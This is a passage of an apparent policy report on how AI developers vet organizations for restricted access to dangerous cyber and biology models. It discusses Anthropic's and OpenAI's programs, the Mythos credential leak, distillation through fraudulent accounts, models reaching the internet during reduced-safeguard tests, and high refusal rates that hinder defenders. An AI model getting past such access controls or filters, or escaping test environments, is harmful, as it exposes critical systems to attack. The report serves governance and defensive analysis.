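# Vetting outside organizations for early access to dangerous AI models

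## What pre-release access is and what vetting must decide

Pre-release access means that an outside organization can use an AI model before the developer releases it generally, or while the developer restricts it to selected users. Vetting means deciding which organizations get that access and on what terms. It became pressing in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading US developers, offered models with unusual skill in computer security or biology only to organizations they had checked. A trusted partner is an organization that a developer or the US government has selected in this way.

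A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous to release publicly may still have good reason to share it with some organizations, because the dangerous skill is usually also the useful one. A model that can find security flaws in a program can help the program's owner fix them or help an intruder exploit them. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to companies it chose, under the name Project Glasswing. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities.

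Biology has much the same overlap. A model that helps a drug company design proteins could also help someone who wants to build a weapon. When OpenAI launched its life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, only qualified business customers in the United States could use it. Eligible organizations elsewhere have been able to apply since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

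Developers also share models because they do not fully know what they have built, and because the public has little reason to take their word that it is safe. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that outside assessments guard against blind spots and help confirm safety claims.

The term "pre-release" can be slightly misleading, since the restriction may never end. According to the November 2026 product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic now offers one underlying model under two names. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit risky work in security and biology. Vetted organizations can get Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model with some of the filters turned off.

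### Who the outsiders are and what they get

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defense think tank RUSI, distinguishes three communities that seek access: governments, independent evaluators and cyber defenders. Contractors belong on the list too.

Defenders build or maintain software that many others depend on, and they use the model on their own code. They want a large staff to have it at full strength for months. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the about 40 companies that received it. Life scientists who need the model's biology skills are in a similar position.

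Government testers assess what a model could do to national security. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this testing. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, ExecutiveGov reported, and developers often gave it models whose safeguards they had reduced or removed. Independent evaluators are outside organizations that test a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. One example is SecureBio, which specializes in biological risk. Contractors are paid to do part of the developer's own work, and may have working accounts even if no one has ever thought of them as partners. An evaluator that a developer hires is also a contractor, so the categories overlap.

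The most limited form of access is filtered use over the internet. The model runs on the developer's servers, and automatic filters block requests the developer considers dangerous. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, will look for vulnerabilities but will not write exploits, which are working code that takes advantage of them. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, requests for exploits go to a different model.

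With reduced safeguards, the outside organization connects to the model in the same way, but the developer switches off some filters or supplies a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse requests. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, helpful-only variants, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and the reasoning traces of its internal safety monitors.

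*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by how much of the model's internals the tester can see. With black-box access, the tester sees questions and answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and the ability to retrain the model on the tester's own data. White-box access is full access to the model. Each step lets testers find more, since no sample of questions can cover everything a person might ask, but it also reveals more about the model. From the probabilities alone, a skilled outsider can work out parts of its design. Access to a helpful-only model counts as black-box on this scale, so the scale does not measure how dangerous a model is in the tester's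 hands.

Handing over the weights is a much bigger step. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model on private machines, train away its safeguards and pass on copies without the developer seeing any of it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes letting credentialed researchers download the weights of some high-risk models, much as medical data collections such as UK Biobank share their data. That may suit some research, but a repository that discovers a breach cannot recall weights that have already been downloaded. By contrast, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, Glasswing partners reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's interface or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and an account can be closed. Even white-box study does not require giving testers the weights. Charnock and colleagues point to interfaces that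 keep the weights on the developer's servers, and to tests on the developer's premises.

### How a partner can cause harm

From here on, this report uses an invented company, Larkfield Controls of Ohio, as an example. Larkfield writes the software that runs the pumps in a few hundred American water systems. It has applied for access to a restricted model so that it can search its own code for flaws.

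Someone at Larkfield could use the model to carry out an attack. Charnock and colleagues consider the case of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model for a cyberattack, and they treat it as extreme. That is probably right for a whole organization, but a single employee with a grudge, or a stranger with an employee's password, is easier to imagine.

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to it. One of them worked for a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic, and the group used that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that they guessed the model's location from leaked knowledge of Anthropic's past practices. The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking, and Anthropic saw no sign of activity beyond the contractor's systems.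 The reporting does not establish Lindner's inference that China must have broken in as well. The episode suggests that one careless account holder can compromise a restricted model, and that person may work for a firm that nobody thought to vet as a partner.

Larkfield might also hand something over because a government tells it to. The best precedent is Microsoft's Active Protections Program, which gives security companies around the world early notice of flaws in Microsoft products. Members used to hear at least 24 hours before the public did, and at least a dozen of them were Chinese. A 2021 Chinese law requires any company or researcher who finds a vulnerability to report it to a government ministry within 48 hours. In July 2025, after hackers had breached more than 400 agencies and corporations through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software, Microsoft cut back what it sends to members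 in countries with such laws. Those members now get a general description instead of sample attack code, and they get it only when the patch comes out.

Suspicion of the program dates back to at least 2012, when Microsoft accused one Chinese member, Hangzhou DPtech, of breaking its non-disclosure agreement (Claims Journal, 2025). Microsoft has not said that a member leaked the SharePoint flaws, and spoke of several working theories. Its remedy does not depend on whether one did, because even an honest member has to obey the law of the country it works in.

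A partner could also use its access to copy the model through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. This is a normal technique when a developer uses it on its own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, issued by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, names six companies and describes their use of proxies and shared subscriptions. Anthropic considers this a safety problem as well as a commercial one, since the copier can release the copied skills without adequate safeguards. These campaigns targeted models on general sale. A trusted partner that did the same would be copying a model with fewer filters, and its heavy traffic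 might look like ordinary work.

An evaluator's findings can also be dangerous. If Larkfield's search succeeds, it will have a file listing the unpatched vulnerabilities in a few hundred water systems, and anyone who steals that file won't need the model. Evaluators also accumulate equally sensitive material, such as working methods for defeating safeguards. UK AISI notes that the Canadian AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to explain their methods but withhold details of that kind. Charnock and colleagues also worry that evaluators who serve several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Even testers with no ill intent need secure equipment. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during external cyber tests with reduced safeguards.

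A conflict of interest can cause harm even if nothing leaks. An evaluator that depends on the developer's money may test too leniently, and a dangerous model could then be released with a favorable report. Tech Policy Press argues that many assessors are small enough for this to be a real danger. Under SecureBio's published rules, it accepts payment to cover its costs for some assessments and takes no money for others. It never accepts funding that depends on the result, and developers may ask it to redact business secrets but not unfavorable findings. These are SecureBio's own promises, and outsiders can check only some of them.

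### What it costs to keep a good partner out

These dangers are a reason to keep the list of partners short. But if Anthropic turns Larkfield away, the holes in the pump software will remain until somebody else finds them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that a fully closed model carries less risk of misuse, but that its benefit to defenders can become narrow and depend on the vendor's private choices. A similar problem arises in biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards hinder some legitimate researchers, and its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that people who defend against biological threats need tools as powerful as the threats. That argument may still be right, but OpenAI has an interest in it because it sells such tools.

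Shutting out a good evaluator means a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until the model is public. Letting an evaluator in but giving it too little time is also a problem. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The European Union's code of practice, by contrast, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

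RUSI also raises a political risk. Countries that cannot see the criteria or appeal against them have a reason to build their own models, or to adopt Chinese ones whose weights anyone can download. This is a forecast, and some of the evidence for it is weak. One of the essay's examples, Latam-GPT, dates from February 2026, before Anthropic had announced Mythos, so exclusion from Mythos cannot explain it. The complaint about unpublished criteria is stronger, because an applicant that does not know why it failed cannot fix the problem.

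The people who decide on access will tend to err toward refusal, because newspapers report on a partner that leaks but not on a flaw that a rejected applicant would have found.

### Six questions about an applicant

Between the harms and the costs, a developer or a government has six things to find out about Larkfield.

1. Need: does its work require this model, and in which form?
2. Competence: can it do something useful with what it gets?
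3. Security: can it keep its accounts, findings and test machines away from everyone else?
4. Ownership and control: who could order it to hand something over?
5. Independence: does anyone with a stake in its findings pay for them or edit them?
6. Conduct after admission: who will notice if it misbehaves or changes hands, and what can they do about it?

A good answer to one of these questions does little to settle the others. Larkfield clearly needs to search its code, but a generally available model that finds flaws without writing exploits might be enough. With two security engineers, Larkfield might find three hundred flaws and patch ten, leaving it with a list more useful to a thief than to itself. It could also be owned entirely by Ohioans and still keep its passwords in a shared spreadsheet.

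How much each question matters also depends on the kind of partner. Anthropic could buy a tenth of Larkfield without making the pumps any worse, but buying a tenth of an independent evaluator would be a serious problem.

Vetting must also cover conduct after admission, because admission rests on a prediction of how an organization will behave, and its staff and investors can change. Microsoft continuously reviews the members of its program and expels those that break their contracts. By default, Anthropic keeps 30 days of data on the use of Mythos models to look for misuse.

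Developers' published criteria cover some of these questions better than others. OpenAI judges applicants for GPT-Rosalind on three principles: beneficial use, governance and safety oversight, and controlled access with strong security. These cover need, security and part of conduct. They do not include ownership, though OpenAI may well look into it.

### Ownership, control and influence

Owners hold shares, which normally give them part of the profits and a vote. Suppose Larkfield's two founders hold 60 percent of it and a Delaware investment fund holds the other 40. On paper, all the owners are American, but the fund belongs to a Luxembourg holding company, which belongs to one investor in a country whose intelligence services are interested in American water systems. That investor is a beneficial owner of Larkfield, meaning a person who ultimately owns or controls an organization, whether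 directly or through holding companies or funds. Regulators have rules for calculating a stake held through several such layers.

Control is the power to decide an organization's important matters, such as who runs it and whether to sell it. It doesn't depend on owning most of the shares. If the founders promised the fund three of the five board seats, the investor abroad controls Larkfield with only 40 percent of the shares. This is foreign control even if those three directors have sided with the founders at every meeting, because having the power is enough. (US law has its own detailed test.) If the fund instead held 70 percent of the shares but had no votes or board seats, it would own most of the company without controlling it.

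Foreign influence is leverage that stops short of control. Even if the fund had no stake and the founders owned all of Larkfield, a state-owned water company abroad would still provide a third of its sales, and a bank in the same country could still call in its largest loan at a month's notice. Neither has a vote, but if an official there politely asked to see what the new model had found, the founders would have to consider the risk to their payroll before answering. A share register doesn't show this leverage. It is also hard to decide how much is too much, since almost any company that trades abroad is subject to some.

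US agencies have long dealt with these problems in other fields. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in US businesses for national security risk. Team Telecom, an interagency committee, advises the Federal Communications Commission on foreign participation in telecommunications.

A mitigation agreement is an option between approval and refusal, in which an organization accepts binding conditions that reduce a security risk enough for approval. For the version of Larkfield with the foreign fund, the conditions might be that the fund gives up its board seats, that only a dozen named employees in Ohio use the model, and that an outside auditor reads the logs every month. If that version also had the foreign loan, none of these conditions would address the loan, and the agreement would have to require a new lender.

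## Project Glasswing: a developer selects its own partners

Anthropic chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview itself. Its April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven outside partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Cisco, Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations, which Anthropic did not name, would also use the model on important software. Many partners had already had the model for several weeks, so Anthropic had chosen them before the public knew about the program.

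Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for partners. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced (a token is a piece of text, often a short word). Maintainers of open-source software, which is free shared code that most commercial products contain, could apply through a separate program. Other organizations seem to have needed an invitation, such as the one Anthropic gave the American bank Fifth Third, according to PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026).

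### The leak through a vendor

Two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg reported that the private forum group had gained access to Mythos. The evidence is fairly good. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person but also saw screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic first said it was investigating, and later came close to confirming the report. A bulletin from California's state cybersecurity center, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), relayed Anthropic's statement that it had revoked the unauthorized access and had no other such concerns.

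Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that the group got in through a computer system reserved for Anthropic's own vendors, so the leak does not appear to have come through a Glasswing partner or a partner's supplier. The group also used information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

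Anthropic's choice of 50 partners, however careful, did nothing to stop this. Vetting has to start from a list of everyone who can log in, including the developer's own vendors. The group still had access when Bloomberg published, after two weeks of regular use, so Anthropic's monitoring had most likely missed it.

Partners' suppliers pose the same risk, though no public case involves one. Suppose Larkfield gets into the program, finds three hundred flaws and hires a testing firm to sort them. The firm now has a list of flaws in the pump software, and perhaps a login, but Anthropic has vetted only Larkfield. Such arrangements are normal, and Glasswing partners were using third parties to sort the model's findings within the first weeks.

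### The White House objection

In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, and an unnamed official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

One of the two reasons the reports gave was security, since a model that can find and exploit software flaws becomes harder to contain as more organizations hold accounts. David Lindner of Contrast Security had made the same point about the leak a week earlier, when he told Quiroz-Gutierrez that each addition to the group made exposure to the wrong person more likely.

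The other reason was computing capacity. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors and that its new supply deals would take time to help, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. The National Security Agency used the model, and Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) describes a concern that more customers could mean worse service for the government. An Anthropic spokesperson rejected this in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), saying that "Compute is not a constraint" and that the company was talking with the government about bringing more parties in.

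These objections are very different. A maker of hospital software could have excellent security and no foreign investors, and still lose its place so that the NSA gets faster answers. A government may reasonably want that, but this rations a scarce service, and a rejected company could do nothing to improve its chances. It is unclear from public accounts which reason mattered more. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models, and had labeled the company a supply-chain risk. That may have influenced its view, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

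### The June expansion

On June 2, about five weeks later, Anthropic announced roughly 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, more than twice the number the White House had opposed. The company said it had first spent several weeks working with the US government and others. It did not say what had changed the officials' minds, or whether they had approved each partner.

Anthropic's announcement *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the clearest public account of how the company chose its partners. One ground was the damage that an attack could do. Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This figure describes the group and is not a strict cutoff, and Anthropic did not explain how it made the estimate. Each organization also had to meet Anthropic's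 security requirements before it got access, but Anthropic did not list them.

Larkfield would probably not have been selected. Water was one of the sectors that Anthropic wanted to add, but a few hundred water systems are unlikely to serve anything like 100 million people. There is a good argument for choosing by reach, since every new partner adds some risk of a leak, and that risk is easiest to justify where one repair protects the most people. But large vendors tend to have good security teams already, and a small supplier with two engineers may be easier to attack and need help the most.

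These grounds cover need and security, two of the six questions about an applicant. Anthropic did not say in its April or June announcement whether it checks who owns an applicant, how many organizations it had turned down, or how a partner could lose its place. Foreign ties became an issue in June, in a dispute over a South Korean partner.

Anthropic also did not identify the new partners or their countries, as ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* pointed out. Some names became public in other ways. The telecom company BT was the first British firm to announce that it had joined, and the Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). There is a case for secrecy, since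 a list of partners would show which organizations are likely to hold files of unpatched flaws, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from comparing Anthropic's choices with its criteria.

### What the partners found

By May 22, Anthropic and its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they rated high or critical in severity. Most partners had found hundreds each. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update, Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic systems, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its staff judged the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Palo Alto Networks shipped a release with more than five times its usual number of patches.

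Partners later reported a much larger total of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. But fewer than half of those partners said how many flaws they had patched, Todd noted in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

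These numbers are good evidence that admission greatly benefits an organization that owns important code, but weaker evidence that the organization needed Mythos in particular. The closest comparison comes from Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, a model on general sale. However, the two versions contained different code, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Organizations that Anthropic turned away could still make good use of public models. Customers using one of these, Claude Opus 4.7, with Anthropic's scanning tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

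The totals also can't show that Anthropic chose the right organizations, because almost any large software company using Mythos would have found hundreds of flaws. Judging the selection would require knowing which flaws the excluded organizations would have found and how many people those flaws put at risk.

The sharpest public criticism is that few of the flaws Anthropic found have been fixed. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, out of nearly 38,000 that Anthropic said it had found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers and were still waiting for a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer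 tool curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports that Anthropic had sent and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

This criticism is fair, but it mostly concerns a different activity. The ledger covers flaws that Anthropic reports to open-source projects. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the ledger doesn't change when Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own products and quietly patches it. So 217 is not the number of flaws the partners fixed, which nobody outside knows. The open-source count has also risen, with patches confirmed for 629 of Anthropic's findings by the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

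Anthropic agrees that repair is the bottleneck. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it reported that its people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by October. The same day, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. If repair is the bottleneck, a developer choosing partners should ask how many flaws an applicant can fix in a month, which may matter more than how many people use the applicant's software.

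### Who can apply now

Anthropic has since moved from invitations to applications, and has also found ways to share the model's results without giving direct access to it. In August it put Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, inside its scanning product Claude Security. A customer submits code it owns and gets back a list of flaws with suggested patches, but cannot give Mythos instructions of its own. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a malicious user has little opportunity to steer the model. The scanning product might be all that an organization like Larkfield needs.

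At first, only some verified US organizations could get direct access to the next version, Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had let security professionals use its less capable models with fewer filters. The merged program has three tiers, and its current rules, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), cover both Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2.

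| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorized simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
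| Reviewer | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. New applicants with a similar profile usually won't get it, since Anthropic now considers Defense Access sufficient for most operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. Life scientists have a separate verification program.

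Larkfield would apply for Defense Access, which covers work on its own products. The person applying needs a government photo ID, and the company supplies its legal name, address and registration number. It also describes its security work and attests that it has certain controls, such as two-factor authentication. The upper tiers also require background checks and devices that the organization controls. An in-house attack team must show evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or published research, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Members must let Anthropic retain data on their use, unless they already have an exemption.

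Anthropic relies on the applicant's word for much of this. Software can't determine whether a background check was adequate, but it does enforce some requirements, such as the limit on users. If a Red Team member with 75 permitted users adds a 76th in Anthropic's console, all its workspaces there lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

The rules also address part of the supplier problem. An outside testing firm has to apply in its own name, and a member that uses its access to serve customers without approval can be removed from the program. But the rules don't cover Anthropic's own vendors, where the April leak occurred.

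Anthropic now says more about removal and refusals than it did in June. It may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and a rejected applicant may try again after seven days. The list of what applicants should prepare still does not include their owners' names. Anthropic may look these up from the registration number, and the government may do so for the top tier. But if Larkfield passed in October and sold 40 percent of its shares to the fund in December, the sale would not obviously break any usage policy.

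### Whether a developer should choose

Speed is the best argument for letting Anthropic choose its own partners. The company reported 10,000 serious flaws less than seven weeks after announcing the model. In June it expected many other developers to have similarly skilled models within 6 to 12 months, and a defender given access after that would get little or no head start. A slow, careful review could easily have used up most of the time the restriction was meant to give defenders.

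Anthropic also knows the model better than any agency does and can measure what each kind of access allows, while a government office would have had to ask Anthropic for those results. Anthropic tested the three settings below the top tier on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated multi-stage attacks. The filters stopped the public version at the first prompt in every trial and stopped Defense Access in 46 of 50 trials. They never stopped Red Team Access, which completed 34 of the 50, as many as the model completed without safeguards, according to Todd.

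The commercial objection is that Anthropic is choosing its own customers. Partners pay once their credits run out, and three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. A reputation for having built something too dangerous to sell may also help Anthropic's business. Sam Altman called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing," though he runs OpenAI, a competitor. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has rejected anyone for commercial reasons, and Google, which builds rival models, was among the first partners. But Anthropic does not publish its refusals, so an outsider would have great difficulty finding such a case.

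The lack of access to intelligence is a harder problem, because good intentions don't fix it. With effort, Anthropic might trace Larkfield's Delaware fund to the holding company in Luxembourg. An intelligence agency might know whether the investor behind that company takes instructions from a foreign security service, but a private company has no lawful way to find out.

Anthropic has accepted this in part, since it reviews the top tier jointly with the government. The arrangement looks weakest for Red Team Access. Up to 75 people in an organization can use a model whose filters stopped none of the simulated attacks, and the published rules give the government no role in choosing the organization. Anthropic says it still blocks actions such as deploying ransomware, and it monitors use, but safety depends mostly on a review that Anthropic aims to finish in two weeks.

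If the government made the whole decision, its own interests would influence the choice, as the argument over computing capacity showed. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually be the best place for this kind of security work. Such a body would have less reason to favor paying customers, but it would still depend on the agencies for intelligence and on the developers for knowledge of their models.

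## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber: identity checks and access tiers

OpenAI takes applications for access to its restricted cyber models, and the more it has verified about an applicant, the more the models will do for them. The program began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. It is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products, and is called Daybreak Access, though OpenAI still uses the old name too.

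OpenAI checks who the user is because a request often reveals little about the user's intent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". That person may want to patch the code or to break into a system that runs it, and a filter that checks only the request must allow both uses or block both. Blocking both hinders defenders, many of whom were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

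A demonstration from May, in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, shows how verifying a user changes the model's responses. When an unverified user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers to write a scanner instead. For a verified user, it writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. GPT-5.5 still refuses to run the exploit against a live website, even with trusted access. The specialized GPT-5.5-Cyber carries out the attack and takes over the test machine.

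### Who can apply, and what they must prove

There are two tiers above ordinary use, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. These were the terms at the end of November 2026:

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | No application needed | Individuals, companies, governments | Companies |
| Main uses | Code review, patching | Sorting vulnerabilities, malware analysis, incident response | Authorized simulated attacks, vulnerability research |
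| GPT-6 Sol | Usual safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Usual safeguards | Usual safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No | No | Only with separate approval |

Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue. In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals, but it has since closed Red to them, with some exceptions. Applicants need a paid plan, a stricter sign-in setting called Advanced Account Security, and a hardware security key, a small device that holds a login credential that can't be copied off it. A company called Persona then checks their identity. The check includes a government ID and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

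The ID check ties the account to a real person, and the key makes it hard for anyone else to log in as that person. The key would stop a stranger who had stolen a password, but it would do less against someone like the contractor's employee in the Mythos leak, who could have plugged in the key for the others.

An owner of a company's OpenAI account applies for Blue or asks an OpenAI representative about Red. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes two stages. Persona may first ask the company to complete a "Know Your Business" check, the kind banks use to confirm that a customer is a real company. OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself. It does not publish the details of these checks, but it names the broad factors: identity and trust, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. A commercial contract does not guarantee admission.

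Companies with Red must also make staff sign in through the company's central login system. By default, requests to GPT-6 Cyber from a company's software must also come from network addresses on an approved list.

### What each tier unlocks

The gap between Blue and Red is much larger than the gap between Blue and no approval, at least for the riskiest work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complete advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5 percent of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0 percent under Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, under Red, completed 95.0 percent. The previous specialized model had completed 57.3 percent, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

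OpenAI ran this test itself, and it measures whether a model complies with requests more than how skilled it is. On one difficult exploit-writing test, GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue did better than GPT-5.6 Cyber within the standard step limit. Blue removes the outer filters that screen requests, so the main remaining safeguard is the model's own training to refuse. A user who got around that training would have a very capable model.

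That may be why Blue access alone no longer loosens the safeguards on the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and its successors. Astra, released in September, was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which rates dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), such a model, if suitably equipped, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, is also rated Critical.

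### Monitoring and removal

Automated systems monitor traffic to models rated High or Critical for suspicious activity. If a customer's traffic crosses a threshold, OpenAI may suspend the customer's access for seven days while it reviews the activity. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises companies to label each user's requests with a separate identifier. This lets OpenAI suspend one user, after warnings and a human review, when it might otherwise have suspended the whole company. OpenAI acknowledges that it will sometimes flag legitimate work. A customer who needs access back sooner can appeal to support.

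Individuals can also lose Blue without doing anything suspicious. If they turn off Advanced Account Security or remove their last hardware key, their approval may lapse, and they would then have to repeat the identity check and apply again. OpenAI has withdrawn Blue from some individuals because of a technical fault in its verification process, and asked them to reapply. It did not say whether the fault had let in people who should have failed the check.

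For companies, the legal terms matter more. In August they appeared in English in OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian edition of the application form. A company breaches the contract if it gives false information or fails to report a material change to what it submitted. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, or require more documents before access continues. The duty to report changes is useful, and Anthropic's published rules have no obvious equivalent, but the duty covers only the information that the form asked for.

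### Access through a partner

Daybreak Access is for a company's own security work. Members may not build the model into products they sell or use it to provide security services to others. Companies that want to do either can apply to the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which began in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The partner program's members include consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG, and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cloudflare.

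OpenAI offers partners two routes. The first is to build approved capabilities into a product. A customer might press a button to scan its code and get back a list of flaws, much as Anthropic's customers do with Claude Security. The customer has no account on the underlying model but chooses the input, so safety depends on how tightly the partner limits what the product can do.

The second route is managed services, in which the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives only the result. Suppose a consultancy with 20 trained operators works for 300 small suppliers of water systems, including Larkfield. If all 300 applied for themselves, OpenAI would have to check 300 companies and monitor each one's accounts. If they went through the consultancy, OpenAI would have to check and monitor only one company and its 20 operators. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in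 more trusted hands* (2026) confirms that access to the model stays with the partner. Larkfield therefore could not misuse the model directly, even if it kept its passwords in a shared spreadsheet or belonged to a foreign investor.

This would also suit Larkfield because its two engineers couldn't fix three hundred flaws alone, and partners can help with repairs. There are still reasons to vet the customer, since Larkfield ends up with a file of flaws in its own pumps. The consultancy must also confirm that a client owns the systems it wants tested, because a client that lied could get the consultancy to attack someone else. OpenAI lists defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight as safeguards that partners can use "depending on the work", rather than requiring them every time.

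The arrangement would also give the consultancy information about the unpatched flaws of 300 suppliers, making it a far better target for attackers than any single supplier and much more dangerous if the wrong person controlled it.

### A security firm with a foreign parent

Millrace Security, an invented firm of eleven people in Dayton, Ohio, tests software for companies like Larkfield and is applying for Daybreak Red. A holding company in another country owns all of Millrace's shares and appoints its directors. A fund owns the holding company, and an investor close to that country's security service owns the fund.

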